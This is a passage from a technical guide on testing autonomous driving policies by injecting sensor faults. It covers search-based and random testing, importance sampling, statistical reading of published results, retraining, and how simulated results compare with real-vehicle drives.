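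The clean run removes scenarios that Apollo handles badly anyway, but a single run gives little protection against scenarios that fail only some of the time. Suppose a scenario produces a violation in 20 per cent of runs, with or without a fault, and happens to pass its one clean run. FADE attributes violations in a scenario to the fault only if more than five versions cause a violation. If the search tries 40 versions, chance alone would produce violations in more than five of them 84 per cent of the time. Repeating the clean run ten times would expose most such scenarios.

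FADE's random baseline is much fairer than DriveFI's. It draws the same number of fault versions as the genetic search, in the same scenarios, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. The genetic search found more violations for every LiDAR fault and identified more types of harmful camera fault. However, the rule requiring more than five harmful versions may favour the genetic search. Once a genetic algorithm finds one harmful setting, it produces many similar ones, whereas random sampling might find three quite different harmful settings, none of which would count.

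Some violations may also be less serious than they sound. FADE counts both collisions and failures to reach the place where the car without faults finished, so a car that detects a broken LiDAR and stops safely would violate the rule. In other cases the search revealed a specific mistake. When a colour fault tinted the image light red, Apollo misread a green traffic light as red and stopped at the junction.

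### PerturbationDrive: searching over roads and faults together

The worst fault on one road may be harmless on another, so Leonhard and colleagues search over roads and faults together. Each candidate in PerturbationDrive has four settings: the number of turns, the average curvature of the road, the type of fault and its severity level. An evolutionary algorithm works best when nearby numbers have similar effects, but fault types such as "blur" and "false colour" have no natural order. The researchers therefore ranked 49 fault types by how much they disturbed the DAVE-2 network in 2,450 drives. The ranking may not suit another policy, and two neighbours on the list can do similar harm for unrelated reasons.

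*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) explains that the algorithm, NSGAII-DT, looks for non-dominated solutions. The algorithm keeps a drive unless another is at least as good on every measure of harm and better on one, rather than combining the measures into one score. PerturbationDrive measures the average and largest cross-track error, the time to failure and whether the drive failed. The paper says that the search maximises time to failure. This would favour drives that fail late, whereas a search for severe faults would normally favour early failures.

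The stated budget is also inconsistent. A population of 75 over 50 generations gives 3,750 drives, but the paper states a maximum of 7,500 without explaining the difference. At 30 seconds per drive, the search would take either 31 or 62 hours of simulated time.

Leonhard and colleagues report no search results and no comparison with random testing, so it is unclear whether the search is worth those hours. A simple alternative is to test all 49 effects at all five levels on 15 random roads. The 3,675 drives would fit within the smaller budget and give a failure rate for each effect. The search makes more sense if harmful roads are too rare to appear among 15 random ones.

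Search methods do not always outperform random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study in which a learning algorithm had been better than random testing at finding failures, and could not confirm the result. A redesigned algorithm did beat random testing. A tester who adopts a search method should therefore compare it with random testing, using the same number of drives on the same bench.

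### Why failures found are not a failure rate

FADE found an average of 34.2 violations over 100 scenarios for a broken lens. The search kept adjusting the damage to make Apollo fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a broken lens would cause violations in normal driving.

In a hypothetical search on two-second sensor freezes, the tester starts the freeze just before a bend in 80 per cent of drives, although only 4 per cent of randomly timed freezes would begin there.

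| Invented freeze begins | Share at random | Share in search | Drives | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a bend | 4% | 80% | 160 | 120 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Anywhere else | 96% | 20% | 40 | 2 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| **Total** | | | **200** | **122** | | **15.6** |

The car failed 61 per cent of the drives, but most of those drives were at the most dangerous moment. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure by how over- or under-represented its conditions were. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in the population of interest and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over N drives is:

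failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed drives

The weight is 4/80 = 0.05 for a freeze before a bend and 96/20 = 4.8 for any other freeze. The weighted total is 15.6 failures in 200 drives, or 7.8 per cent. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) shows why the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repeated tests. The 7.8 per cent is still a conditional failure rate, because every drive contained a freeze.

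The correction works only if every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected, as *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) specifies. If the tester had tried only freezes before a bend, the estimate would have been about 3 per cent, because weighting can't account for failures under conditions that had no chance of being selected. The tester also has to know the sampling probabilities, which a genetic algorithm such as FADE's doesn't normally provide because each new candidate depends on which earlier ones survived.

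An estimate that is correct on average can still be imprecise. The two failures away from bends contribute more to the estimate than the other 120, and one more would raise it by 2.4 percentage points. The standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 for 200 freezes started at random, so this search made the estimate less precise. If the car never failed away from bends, the true rate would be 3 per cent and the search would be more precise than random starts, with a standard error of 0.17 points compared with 1.2. Importance sampling helps when the tester already has a good idea of where nearly all the failures occur.

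The potential saving is greatest for rare failures. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that estimating a probability of one in 1,000 with a relative error of 1 per cent takes ten million random samples. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system on a simulated highway, without injected faults. Their method adjusted the sampling probabilities as results arrived and was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling.

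*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) warns that this kind of learning may never settle on good probabilities, and that the error can be unbounded. It proposes breaking a rare failure into more common stages. For the invented car, the tester might find that one drive in ten drifts beyond 0.4 m, one in ten of those goes beyond 0.8 m, and one in ten of those crosses the lane edge at 1.1 m. Multiplying the three rates gives a failure rate of one in 1,000. The tester concentrates on drives that have already begun to go wrong.

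### Rerunning what the search found

A search that keeps every failed drive also collects accidental failures. Suppose it tries 1,000 settings on the invented car. Ten are harmful and cause failure 90 per cent of the time, while the other 990 fail 2 per cent of the time because the test bench is unreliable. The search would collect about 29 failures, about 20 of them accidental. Running each of the 29 settings ten more times takes 290 drives, or two hours of simulated time. The harmful settings would fail about nine times in ten, and most of the others would not fail at all. The tester should also run the same roads without the fault, in case the road caused the failure.

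The published searches differ in how well they check this. DriveFI tested its predictions in simulation but does not report how many of the 460 hazards recurred on a second run. Tian and colleagues repeated whole searches and found similar totals each time. They also recreated selected violations on a real car, with average success rates from 60 to 92 per cent depending on the fault.

A fault that recurs may still be one no real sensor would produce. Search algorithms tend to push settings towards the ends of their permitted ranges, so those ranges largely determine what the search finds. If the tester allows camera freezes of up to ten seconds, the search will probably return ten-second freezes, even if the longest in the car's log lasted 0.6 seconds. The tester should set the limits before the search begins, based on the camera's measurements or a known cause of failure. After confirming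 a failure, the tester can shorten the freeze step by step until the car passes. If the car still fails at 0.6 seconds, the developer has a realistic fault to repair.

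## Reading the results and retesting after retraining

Before repairing anything, the developer has to work out which faults matter and how the car fails under each one. The 2025 campaign by Lambertenghi and colleagues is good practice material because its tables contain details missing from its averages. The campaign tested the DAVE-2 network with 33 image changes, each at five severities on ten roads, in two simulators (Udacity and Donkey Car). That made 50 drives per change in each simulator, or 3,300 in total. DAVE-2 controlled the throttle as well as the steering, and a drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. With clean images, the car completed all ten roads in both simulators.

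### One image change, two simulators

The ranges below are 95 per cent Wilson intervals calculated from the reported counts.

| Image change | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% (19–44%) | 96% (87–99%) |
| Higher contrast | 90% (79–96%) | 52% (39–65%) |
| Poisson noise | 100% (93–100%) | 98% (90–100%) |
| Zigzag lines | 100% (93–100%) | 100% (93–100%) |

Poisson noise caused one failure in Donkey Car and none in the other simulator. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so this difference is no reason to think that the noise is worse in Donkey Car. Small differences within a simulator also need caution. In Donkey Car, 13 of the 33 changes caused two failures or fewer, and any ranking of those 13 would mostly reflect chance.

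The difference between the snow results is real. The intervals treat the 50 drives as independent, although each road appears five times. But even if the 50 drives gave only as much information as 23 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the intervals would be about 15 to 50 per cent and 80 to 99 per cent, which still don't overlap.

It is harder to say why the results differ between the simulators. Udacity simulates the friction of the wheels, while Donkey Car calculates the car's movement directly from the commands. The scenery is also different, and each simulator had its own trained copy of DAVE-2. Any of these could explain the result. Udacity is not simply the harder simulator, because higher contrast hurt driving far more in Donkey Car. The average success rates over all 33 changes, 74 per cent in Udacity and 85 per cent in Donkey Car, hide this reversal. The 30 per cent for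 snow applies to one network in one simulator, so a tester shouldn't quote it as a general measure of how dangerous snow is.

### What an average over five severities hides

The campaign's main table pools the five severity levels. The values in its mislabelled "standard deviation" column match ten times the variance, across levels, in the number of roads completed. If that is what the column contains, readers can recover some of the results by level. For example, increased saturation in Donkey Car has an average of 46 per cent, or 23 completed drives, and a value of 258 in that column, and only one set of five whole numbers fits both figures.

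| Image change and simulator | Average success | Roads completed per level, best to worst | Road exits | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, Udacity | 86% | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 2 | 5 |
| False colour, Udacity | 24% | 9, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Increased saturation, Donkey Car | 46% | 10, 10, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Phase scrambling, Donkey Car | 46% | 10, 9, 3, 1, 0 | 21 | 6 |

With increased saturation, the car completed every road at two levels and none at two others, so the average of 46 per cent doesn't describe its driving at any level. A developer needs to know where the driving starts to fail, and here the car goes from completing every road to completing none within a step or two of severity. The next drives should use strengths between those levels.

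Gaussian noise has the opposite pattern, with one or two failures at every level. If noise caused these failures, more noise should have caused more of them. They may instead come from one or two difficult roads or an unreliable test bench. If the researchers drove each road only once without noise, the clean runs can't rule out either explanation, because a car that failed 14 per cent of its clean drives would still complete ten out of ten about 22 per cent of the time.

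### Failure types and driving times

In Donkey Car, the policy has the same success rate under increased saturation and phase scrambling (which jumbles the wave patterns that make up an image), but the two faults need different repairs. Under increased saturation, the car never left the road and ran out of time in all 27 failures, which suggests a throttle problem. Under phase scrambling, it failed mostly by leaving the road.

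Small counts also make it uncertain which type of failure a fault is more likely to cause. Gaussian noise in Udacity caused five timeouts and two road exits. If both types were equally likely, seven failures would split at least this unevenly about 45 per cent of the time. JPEG compression caused 16 timeouts and one exit, which is much stronger evidence that it causes timeouts more often than exits.

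Driving times can reveal changes that the success rate misses. Under Poisson noise, the average drive time fell from 97 seconds with clean images to 50 in Udacity, and from 102 to 52 in Donkey Car, so the car apparently drove about twice as fast. That would be alarming on a real road, yet the success rates were 100 and 98 per cent.

However, at least part of the time column is wrong. It covers only successful drives, which have to finish within 200 seconds, but the listed averages in Udacity are 221 seconds for a change of image scale and 324 for a sideways shift. Including timed-out drives by mistake wouldn't explain this, since they end at 200 seconds and can't raise the average above that. Until someone checks the logs, I would treat the Poisson result only as a reason to look at the car's speed.

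Averages over successful drives are also hard to compare, because a fault can change which roads the car completes. In Udacity, the 15 successful drives in snow took 33 seconds on average, perhaps because the car completed only the shortest roads. A fair comparison of times uses only the roads that the car completed both with and without the fault.

### A results table for the invented car

Every result should be reported with the clean baseline. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models on pairs of CARLA routes. Each pair shared the same location and traffic, but one route contained something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. TCP's success rate fell from 39 to 31 per cent, and HiP-AD's fell from 71 to 57 per cent. Both models lost about a fifth of their successes, but the drop was 14 percentage points for HiP-AD and only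 eight for TCP. Readers can calculate both the relative and the absolute drop if the report gives both success rates.

Their results also show that an average can hide severe failures on particular routes. On a score that combines success rate and driving score, the seven models lost 16 per cent on average. On routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping at a completely blocked road, the four best models lost 54 per cent. When the obstacle was a wall, usually with a picture of a road on it, their scores fell from nearly perfect to zero.

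*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) presents results compactly, with one outcome per severity level and a letter for the type of failure, so readers can find the level where problems begin. It also reports how much of the route the car completed and its cross-track error before a failure, excluding the last five metres so that the failure itself doesn't dominate the figure.

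The table below does something similar for two faults from the invented campaign, each at one severity on 100 roads. Collisions, boundary exits and unsafe stops or timeouts count as failures.

| Invented result | Dirt, whole drive | One-second freeze at a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a healthy camera | 4 | 4 |
| Failures with the fault | 18 | 35 |
| Roads failed only with the fault | 15 | 31 |
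| Roads failed only with a healthy camera | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary exits | 9 | 33 |
| Collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Unsafe stops or timeouts | 7 | 0 |
| Median time from fault to exit or collision | 11 s | 1.4 s |
| Location of exits and collisions | 9 in right-hand bends, 2 on straights | 17 in left-hand bends, 18 in right-hand bends |

The median time leaves out stops and timeouts, because a timeout's time is just the limit the tester chose. The freeze leaves 1.4 seconds for a monitor or a person to react. Dirt is on the lens from the start, so its 11 seconds may only measure how long the car takes to reach the first difficult bend.

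Dirt causes exits mainly in right-hand bends, so the developer should check whether the smear covers the line on that side. Where traffic keeps right, the 18 freeze failures in right-hand bends are the more dangerous ones, because the car goes straight on into the oncoming lane. Averaging the two faults into a single failure rate of 26.5 per cent would hide where each one causes failures.

### Did retraining help?

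Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained DAVE-2 to imitate a conventional controller that was given the course of the road. They first trained the network on the controller's driving with clean images. The network then drove two new roads with altered images, while they recorded what the controller would have done at each moment. One training pass over these recordings produced the retrained network.

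They tested both versions in Udacity on a separate set of roads, with clean images and in seven weather and lighting conditions rendered by the simulator itself. The paper reports 15 roads, but its failure counts and percentages are consistent with 14.

| Condition in Udacity | Roads completed before, of 14 | Roads completed after, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 11 |
| Dawn | 8 | 9 |
| Dark overcast | 7 | 12 |
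| Rain | 6 | 11 |
| Snow | 5 | 11 |
| Moonshine | 3 | 11 |
| Starry night | 3 | 11 |
| Fog | 2 | 8 |

For dark overcast, the paper reports a success rate of 5 per cent before retraining, alongside seven failures. Seven failures on 14 roads would give a success rate of 50 per cent, so the 5 is probably a misprint for 50. The paper's largest claimed gain, 80 percentage points, depends on this number. If the rate was 50 per cent, the gain is 36 points, and the largest gains are the 57 points for moonshine and starry night.

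After retraining, the network drove better in every condition, including the clean one, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with weather. Comparing each condition with the clean result isolates the effect of weather. Before retraining, the network completed four fewer roads in snow than with clean images, and afterwards it completed equal numbers in both. In fog the gap narrowed from seven roads to three. Retraining therefore seems to have reduced the effect of weather. In five of the eight conditions the retrained network completed 11 roads, which suggests that it may be failing on the same three roads whatever the weather.

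The evidence of improvement is strongest for the two night conditions. If no road got worse, eight roads changed from failure to success in each, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The improvement with clean images is only two roads and could easily be luck. Retraining also made the steering less steady in every condition except fog. With clean images, the campaign's measure of steering jitter rose from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent of the lane width.

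The experiment can't show that the altered images produced the gain. Retraining also added two extra roads, on which the controller supplied corrections for the network's own mistakes. The extra roads and the corrections could each have helped without any blur or noise. The experiment lacks a comparison with a network retrained on clean images from the same two roads, with the same controller and amount of data.

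The network had also seen some kinds of weather in training. The altered images included artificial snow, fog and brightness changes, which may resemble the simulator's versions. They did not include rain, but the network still gained five roads in rain. This is a hopeful sign that the training carried over to something new, although five roads is a small number.

### A test drawn from the training catalogue

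The overlap is greater in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. Its policy estimates how reliable each region of the camera image and the LiDAR data is, and gives less weight to doubtful regions. It learned to do this by training on eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of LiDAR fault. The test corrupted every frame with faults from the same set, using Longest6, a benchmark of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The main comparison was with TransFuser, which combines the two sensors without estimating their reliability.

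| Corrupted sensor | TransFuser's driving score | New policy's driving score | Gain, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 10.5 (−5 to 26) |
| LiDAR | 36.4 | 44.9 | 8.5 (−6 to 23) |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 13.7 (−1 to 29) |

The intervals are wide because each score averages only three runs of the route set, and the runs varied by five to seven points. All three intervals include zero, but the new policy scores higher in every row. Comparing the two policies route by route might give a clearer answer.

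The results table has no row for driving without faults. A policy that was ten points better at driving in general could produce the same gains, so the scores don't show that the new policy loses less when a sensor fails.

The researchers held out the routes, random seeds and exact severities to avoid testing on the training examples, and some tests went beyond the severities used in training. But the types of fault were the same in training and testing. It is also unclear whether TransFuser was trained on the faults. If it was trained only on clean data, part of the gain may come from exposure to the faults rather than from the new design.

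A separate experiment hid random pixels or elliptical patches instead of using the named faults. With about half of both sensors' data hidden, the typical error in the planned path was about 0.3 m with the reliability estimates and 1.3 m without them. This is closer to a test on unseen faults, but it measured planned paths, not completed routes. The ellipses also weren't entirely new, because the training catalogue uses elliptical patches to imitate mud on the lens.

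Training on a fault didn't guarantee that the policy would recognise it. Total loss of the camera signal raised the policy's estimate of camera uncertainty to 37.5 times the normal level, but a colour shift raised it to only 1.1 times. The paper doesn't establish whether colour shifts also harm the driving.

### How far training on one fault carries over

It is reasonable to train the policy on the faults used in the test. If dirty lenses are common, a developer should teach the policy to cope with them, and a better score on dirt is a real improvement. But it is misleading to present that score as evidence of robustness to sensor faults in general.

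The best evidence on carry-over comes from networks that classify photographs. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on various altered images and tested them on motion blur, which was in none of the training sets. Training with shifted or stretched copies laid over each other helped considerably, while training with colour changes didn't. Overlaid shifted copies look much like blur, so the networks trained on them had trained on something similar to blur even though blur itself was left out.

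They then measured the similarity between training changes and test corruptions for 512 training recipes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, recipes with changes more similar to the corruption tended to give fewer errors on it. In one experiment, errors on pixel noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A fault that appears in even a small share of the training images therefore counts as seen.

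Finally, they built a second test from ten corruptions unlike those in the standard benchmark, with strengths chosen so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both tests. On the standard benchmark, a training method called Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, had reduced the error rate by 8.8 percentage points, and AugMix, which blends several kinds of edit, had reduced it by 8.9. On the new corruptions, AugMix still reduced the error rate by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian reduced it by only 1.1.

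Retraining a policy on one fault may not help with another, even if the two look similar to people. *VITA* (2022) cites experiments in which networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform white noise, although people could not tell the two apart. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) cites a study of 12 corruptions in which training on one tended not to help with the others, but also later work in which training on Gaussian noise helped with many. These results are all for photographs, and a driving policy also has to recover from its own errors, so the tester has to measure whether retraining on one fault helps with others.

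### A fair retest

A fair retest has to separate the benefit of training on the faults from the benefit of extra training. The hypothetical developer therefore trains two new versions of the policy on the same additional roads, one with clean images and one with loss of focus added. The developer then tests both versions and the original on 100 roads that were not used to train any of them.

| Failures on 100 new roads (invented) | Original | Retrained, clean images | Retrained, loss of focus |
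|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy camera | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss of focus, as strong as in training | 40 | 35 | 12 |
| Loss of focus, stronger than in training | 70 | 66 | 41 |
| Motion blur, unseen but similar | 38 | 33 | 17 |
| Frozen image, unseen and different | 35 | 31 | 32 |

After retraining, the policy fails on 12 roads under loss of focus, down from 40. Five of the 28 roads that improved would have done so with practice alone, so exposure to the fault accounts for the other 23. Much of the benefit carries over to stronger blur and motion blur, but none carries over to freezes. The developer can claim that the policy copes better with blurred images, but not with sensor faults in general. The full retest takes 1,500 drives, or about ten hours of simulated time.

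Some severity levels should be kept out of training, just as some fault types are. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026) deliberately trains networks that classify vehicle data on the same kinds of corruption used in its test, but only at levels 1 to 3 of 5. Results at levels 4 and 5 show whether the training extends to stronger versions of familiar faults. The tester should also keep some of the injector's material out of training. If the same 36 pictures of dirt appear in training and in the test, the network may learn those pictures instead of how to drive with a dirty lens.

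Two practices in Fail2Drive are worth copying. First, Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on the benchmark's routes, scenarios or objects. They allow general pretraining on large image collections, because nobody can trace everything in them, so "unseen" means unseen in driver training. Second, they checked that the altered routes were still possible to drive. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the simulated world completed 97 per cent of the ordinary routes and 95 per cent of the altered ones, so impossible routes did not cause the learned models' much larger drops. For a sensor fault, setting the severity by human judgement similarly helps ensure that the task is still possible.

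If the policy fails on frozen images and the developer adds them to the training data, the developer can no longer use them to test how the policy handles unseen faults. With only seven faults, there are soon none left to hold out. One solution is to train seven versions of the policy, each on six of the faults, and test each version on the fault left out of its training. This measures how well the training method handles new faults. Closely related faults, such as two kinds of blur, should be kept together, either in training or in testing. The final policy can then train on all seven faults, although no unseen fault remains to test it on.

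After retraining, the tester also needs to repeat every drive, including those the original policy completed. Suppose the original policy and its replacement each fail on 20 of 100 roads, but only eight of those roads are the same. Retesting only the 20 old failures would show 12 repairs and miss the 12 new failures, so the replacement would look better even though it fails just as often overall.

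## Whether the results hold on a real vehicle

In the earlier DAVE-2 campaign, the policy completed 30 per cent of its drives in snow in one simulator and 96 per cent in the other, and a developer can't tell from either figure what a real car would do. Recordings have realistic images but are open-loop, while a simulator closes the loop but only approximates the images and the car's movements. Testing on a real car avoids both problems, but every drive needs a crew and a suitable road, and a failure can damage the car.

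### How a simulator can reach the wrong verdict

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real driving without injecting any faults. They used a small model car with a real camera and built a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks. Their version of DAVE-2 had learned to drive from real camera images.

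| How the camera policy drove | Obstacles close to a bend | Unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, simulated images | failed 5 of 5 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated images | failed 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Real car, real images with simulated obstacles | passed 5 of 5 | failed 3 of 3 |
| Real car, real images | passed 5 of 5 | failed 3 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated performance in some cases and underestimated it in others. Replacing the simulated car with the real one did not correct these errors, but replacing the simulated images with real ones did, so unrealistic images distorted this test more than unrealistic steering. The same problem affects fault injection, because a blurred simulator image differs from the policy's training images in both its blur and its rendering. A policy that fails on that image might have handled a real blurred one.

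The simulator's steering was also inaccurate. The same left-turn commands drove the simulated car in a circle of about 1 m radius and the real car in one of 1.8 m. After a 0.75-second freeze, the invented car needs a turn of 9 m radius to stay in its lane, so a simulator that lets it turn too tightly could record a pass when the real car would leave its lane.

### Seventy-two perturbations on one street

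Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat, on a public street. The street is 450 m long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane. The car drove at 20 km/h, and most of the tests used shorter stretches of the street.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The learned policy was a network similar to DAVE-2 that steered from camera images and had learned from 150 drives on the same street. The other system, Autoware Mini, is not a learned policy. It groups laser points into objects and plans a path around them. The researchers could apply 41 perturbations to the camera images and 31 to the LiDAR data, but these did not include a frozen or delayed stream.

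Each perturbation went through up to three tests. The researchers first applied it to a 128-second recording and measured how much the system's output changed. They then replayed recorded data on the car's computers to check whether the injector could keep up. If it could, they injected the perturbation into the live sensor data while the car drove.

On the road, the researchers started at the highest severity, level 5 for the camera and level 3 for the LiDAR. If the car completed the route, they moved on to the next perturbation. If it failed, they lowered the severity one level at a time. This saves time, since 21 of the 36 camera perturbations tested on the road needed only one drive, but it can miss harm at milder settings. One effect, which draws the outlines of objects, changed the steering on the recording less at high severity than at low. The car passed at level 5, so they did not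 road-test the lower levels that had looked worse on the recording.

The study sorts failures into five classes:

- In an erratic start, the steering swings so much between frames that the drive can't begin.
- In understeer, the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outwards.
- In oversteer, it turns too sharply and leaves its path.
- In an out-of-road failure, it leaves the lane on a straight after a sideways error has built up.
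- In a collision, it touches a fixed obstacle such as a parked car.

These classes are more useful to a developer than "boundary exit" would be, although the class depends partly on what is beside the road. In some of the collisions, the car understeered mildly and had begun to recover, but still drifted into the parked cars. The same steering might have passed on an empty street.

Adding up the outcomes that the paper lists for each severity gives these totals.

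| Outcome on the road | Camera policy | LiDAR system |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations driven | 36 | 20 |
| Passed at the highest severity | 21 | 4 |
| Failed at every severity | 0 | 6 |
| Drives | 72 | 50 |
| Failed drives | 36 | 36 |
| Erratic starts | 12 | 0 |
| Understeer | 5 | 5 |
| Oversteer | 12 | 0 |
| Out of road | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions | 7 | 30 |

The outcomes add up to 122 drives, but the paper gives the total as 119. Either total is too small to include repeats, so the researchers apparently drove each severity only once. A single drive would miss a fault that causes failures 30 per cent of the time in 70 per cent of cases. The 21 camera perturbations under which the car passed at level 5 may therefore include several that often cause failures.

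### How well offline errors predicted failures on the road

For the camera policy, the offline measure was the squared difference between the steering on clean and altered images. Its rank correlation with failure on the road was 0.56 (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.64), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree. The comparison included milder settings of a perturbation only if a stronger setting had already caused a failure, so the correlation might differ if every setting were driven.

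Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst settings offline with the five worst on the road and found no overlap, but this is weak evidence against offline tests. With one drive per setting, every failure rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, so all 36 failed camera drives tie for worst and the "top five" depends on how the tie is broken. Even if all five of the worst offline settings had failed on the road, five settings picked at random from the 36 would miss all of them about 45 per cent of the time. In fact, the four driven perturbations with the highest peak error offline (snowflakes, false colour, a second picture blended into the image, and patches cut out of it) all led to failures on the road at levels 3, 4 and 5.

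Six of the 36 perturbations driven on the road had an average offline error above 1, and all six made the car fail at the highest severity, so a large offline error is a good reason to expect trouble. But nine of the other 30 also made the car fail at that severity, so a small error doesn't justify skipping the driving test. A developer who had road-tested only the six with large errors would have missed nine of the 15 harmful perturbations.

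Pixelation had an average offline error of only 0.10, yet at level 5 the car oversteered after 72 per cent of the route. Raindrops had an error of 0.80, but the car completed the route at level 5. The offline average counts every frame in a recording equally, while on the road a wrong command matters most in a bend or beside a parked car. The camera failures clustered at the start of the route, around the bends in the middle and near the end.

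The car could also complete the route while driving poorly. It finished with the highest severity of an effect that evens out the image's brightness, but its steering was the least steady of all the completed camera drives.

### The LiDAR system failed differently

For the LiDAR system, the offline measure was the share of detected objects that the software still found after the perturbation. The system tended to fail more often when it lost more objects, but the correlation was only 0.40, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.61. Two of the five worst settings appeared in both rankings, but ties again make this overlap hard to interpret.

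Thinning out the laser points reduced the system's detections by 26 per cent on average, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. When random noise affected only the points on detected objects, the system kept 94 per cent of its detections, but the car collided at all three severities. During the drives, the researchers saw vehicles briefly disappear from the detections and then return, which an average detection rate does not show. At 20 km/h the car travels 1.1 m between laser scans, so if an obstacle goes missing for three scans, the planner has no information about it for more than 3 m.

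The experiment can't separate the effect of the sensor from that of the software, so it doesn't show that camera faults themselves cause loss of control or that LiDAR faults themselves cause collisions. The camera fed a network that produced steering directly, while the LiDAR fed a conventional planner. The researchers also tested the two on different days and over different stretches of the street. A learned policy that drives from LiDAR might fail in other ways.

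### Perturbations too slow for a moving car

On the real car, the injector had 33 milliseconds to alter a camera image and 200 to alter a LiDAR scan. Five camera perturbations (rain, fog, zoom blur, Poisson noise and phase scrambling) averaged between 40 and 290 milliseconds, so they were not tested on the road. Eleven of the 31 LiDAR perturbations were too slow in the worst case. One physical model of falling snow took about 36 seconds per scan.

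To get weather into the live LiDAR tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote faster approximations. In these, a laser point at distance d survives with probability:

P(survive) = e^(−αd)

The severity level sets α. With α at 0.02 per metre, for instance, 82 per cent of the points at 10 m remain, but only 37 per cent of those at 50 m. The software also adds a few false points near the car to imitate reflections from drops or flakes.

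The paper describes the fast rain and fog models as more effective than the slow ones because they removed more detections. Being harsher is an advantage only when looking for weaknesses. With the fast fog model, the system kept 77 per cent of its detections, compared with 88 and 95 per cent with the two slower models, and the car failed at every severity, though real fog might have done less harm. A tester who needs a realistic result should first adjust the fast model on recordings until it removes about as many points as the detailed one.

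### Retraining against real mud, rain and glare

The same study retrained the camera network and tested it with physical disturbances instead of injected ones. For the retraining, the researchers added one altered copy of every training image, with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity. They then drove the full 450 m with the original and the retrained network, three times in each condition.

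| Condition | Original network: completed | Retrained network: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Under the four disturbances, the retrained network completed 12 of 12 drives and the original 1 of 12. No single condition is convincing. In mud, the retrained network completed all three of its drives and the original none. If retraining made no difference there, any three of the six drives would be equally likely to be the successful ones. Two of the 20 possible sets of three give all the successes to one network, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.1. For wet ground, the p-value is 0.4.

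The four conditions together are much stronger evidence. The chance of a result this favourable to the retrained network is 1/20 in each of three conditions and 1/5 on wet ground, or one in 40,000 overall. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives one in 20,000. The calculation treats the drives as independent, although the three drives in mud may have shared the same smear and parked cars. The researchers alternated between the two networks, so both at least drove in similar circumstances.

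The improvement is therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain. The retrained network also drove better in normal conditions, where its average cross-track error fell from 1.18 to 1.02 m. Like the earlier DAVE-2 retraining, the study did not compare it with a network retrained on clean images. The perturbations also included artificial raindrops, glare and splatter, so three of the four conditions resembled something in the training data. Wet ground had no obvious counterpart, but its result is the weakest.

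All these drives used one car on one street, which also supplied the training data. The network was trained on the street in autumn and drove it in winter with different cars parked along it, so it couldn't simply repeat a memorised path. Even so, the experiment shows only that the network could handle mud on a street it was trained on.

### Newer policies, tested without a car

Many newer policies are far larger than DAVE-2, and the evidence on how they handle sensor faults comes mostly from recordings. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with ten billion parameters. It receives camera images, writes a short explanation of its decision and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The test was open-loop and used 1,996 recorded clips, with images altered by noise, fog, darkness or excess brightness. The model took 8 to 15 seconds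 per plan on the researchers' hardware, which is too slow to drive a car in real time.

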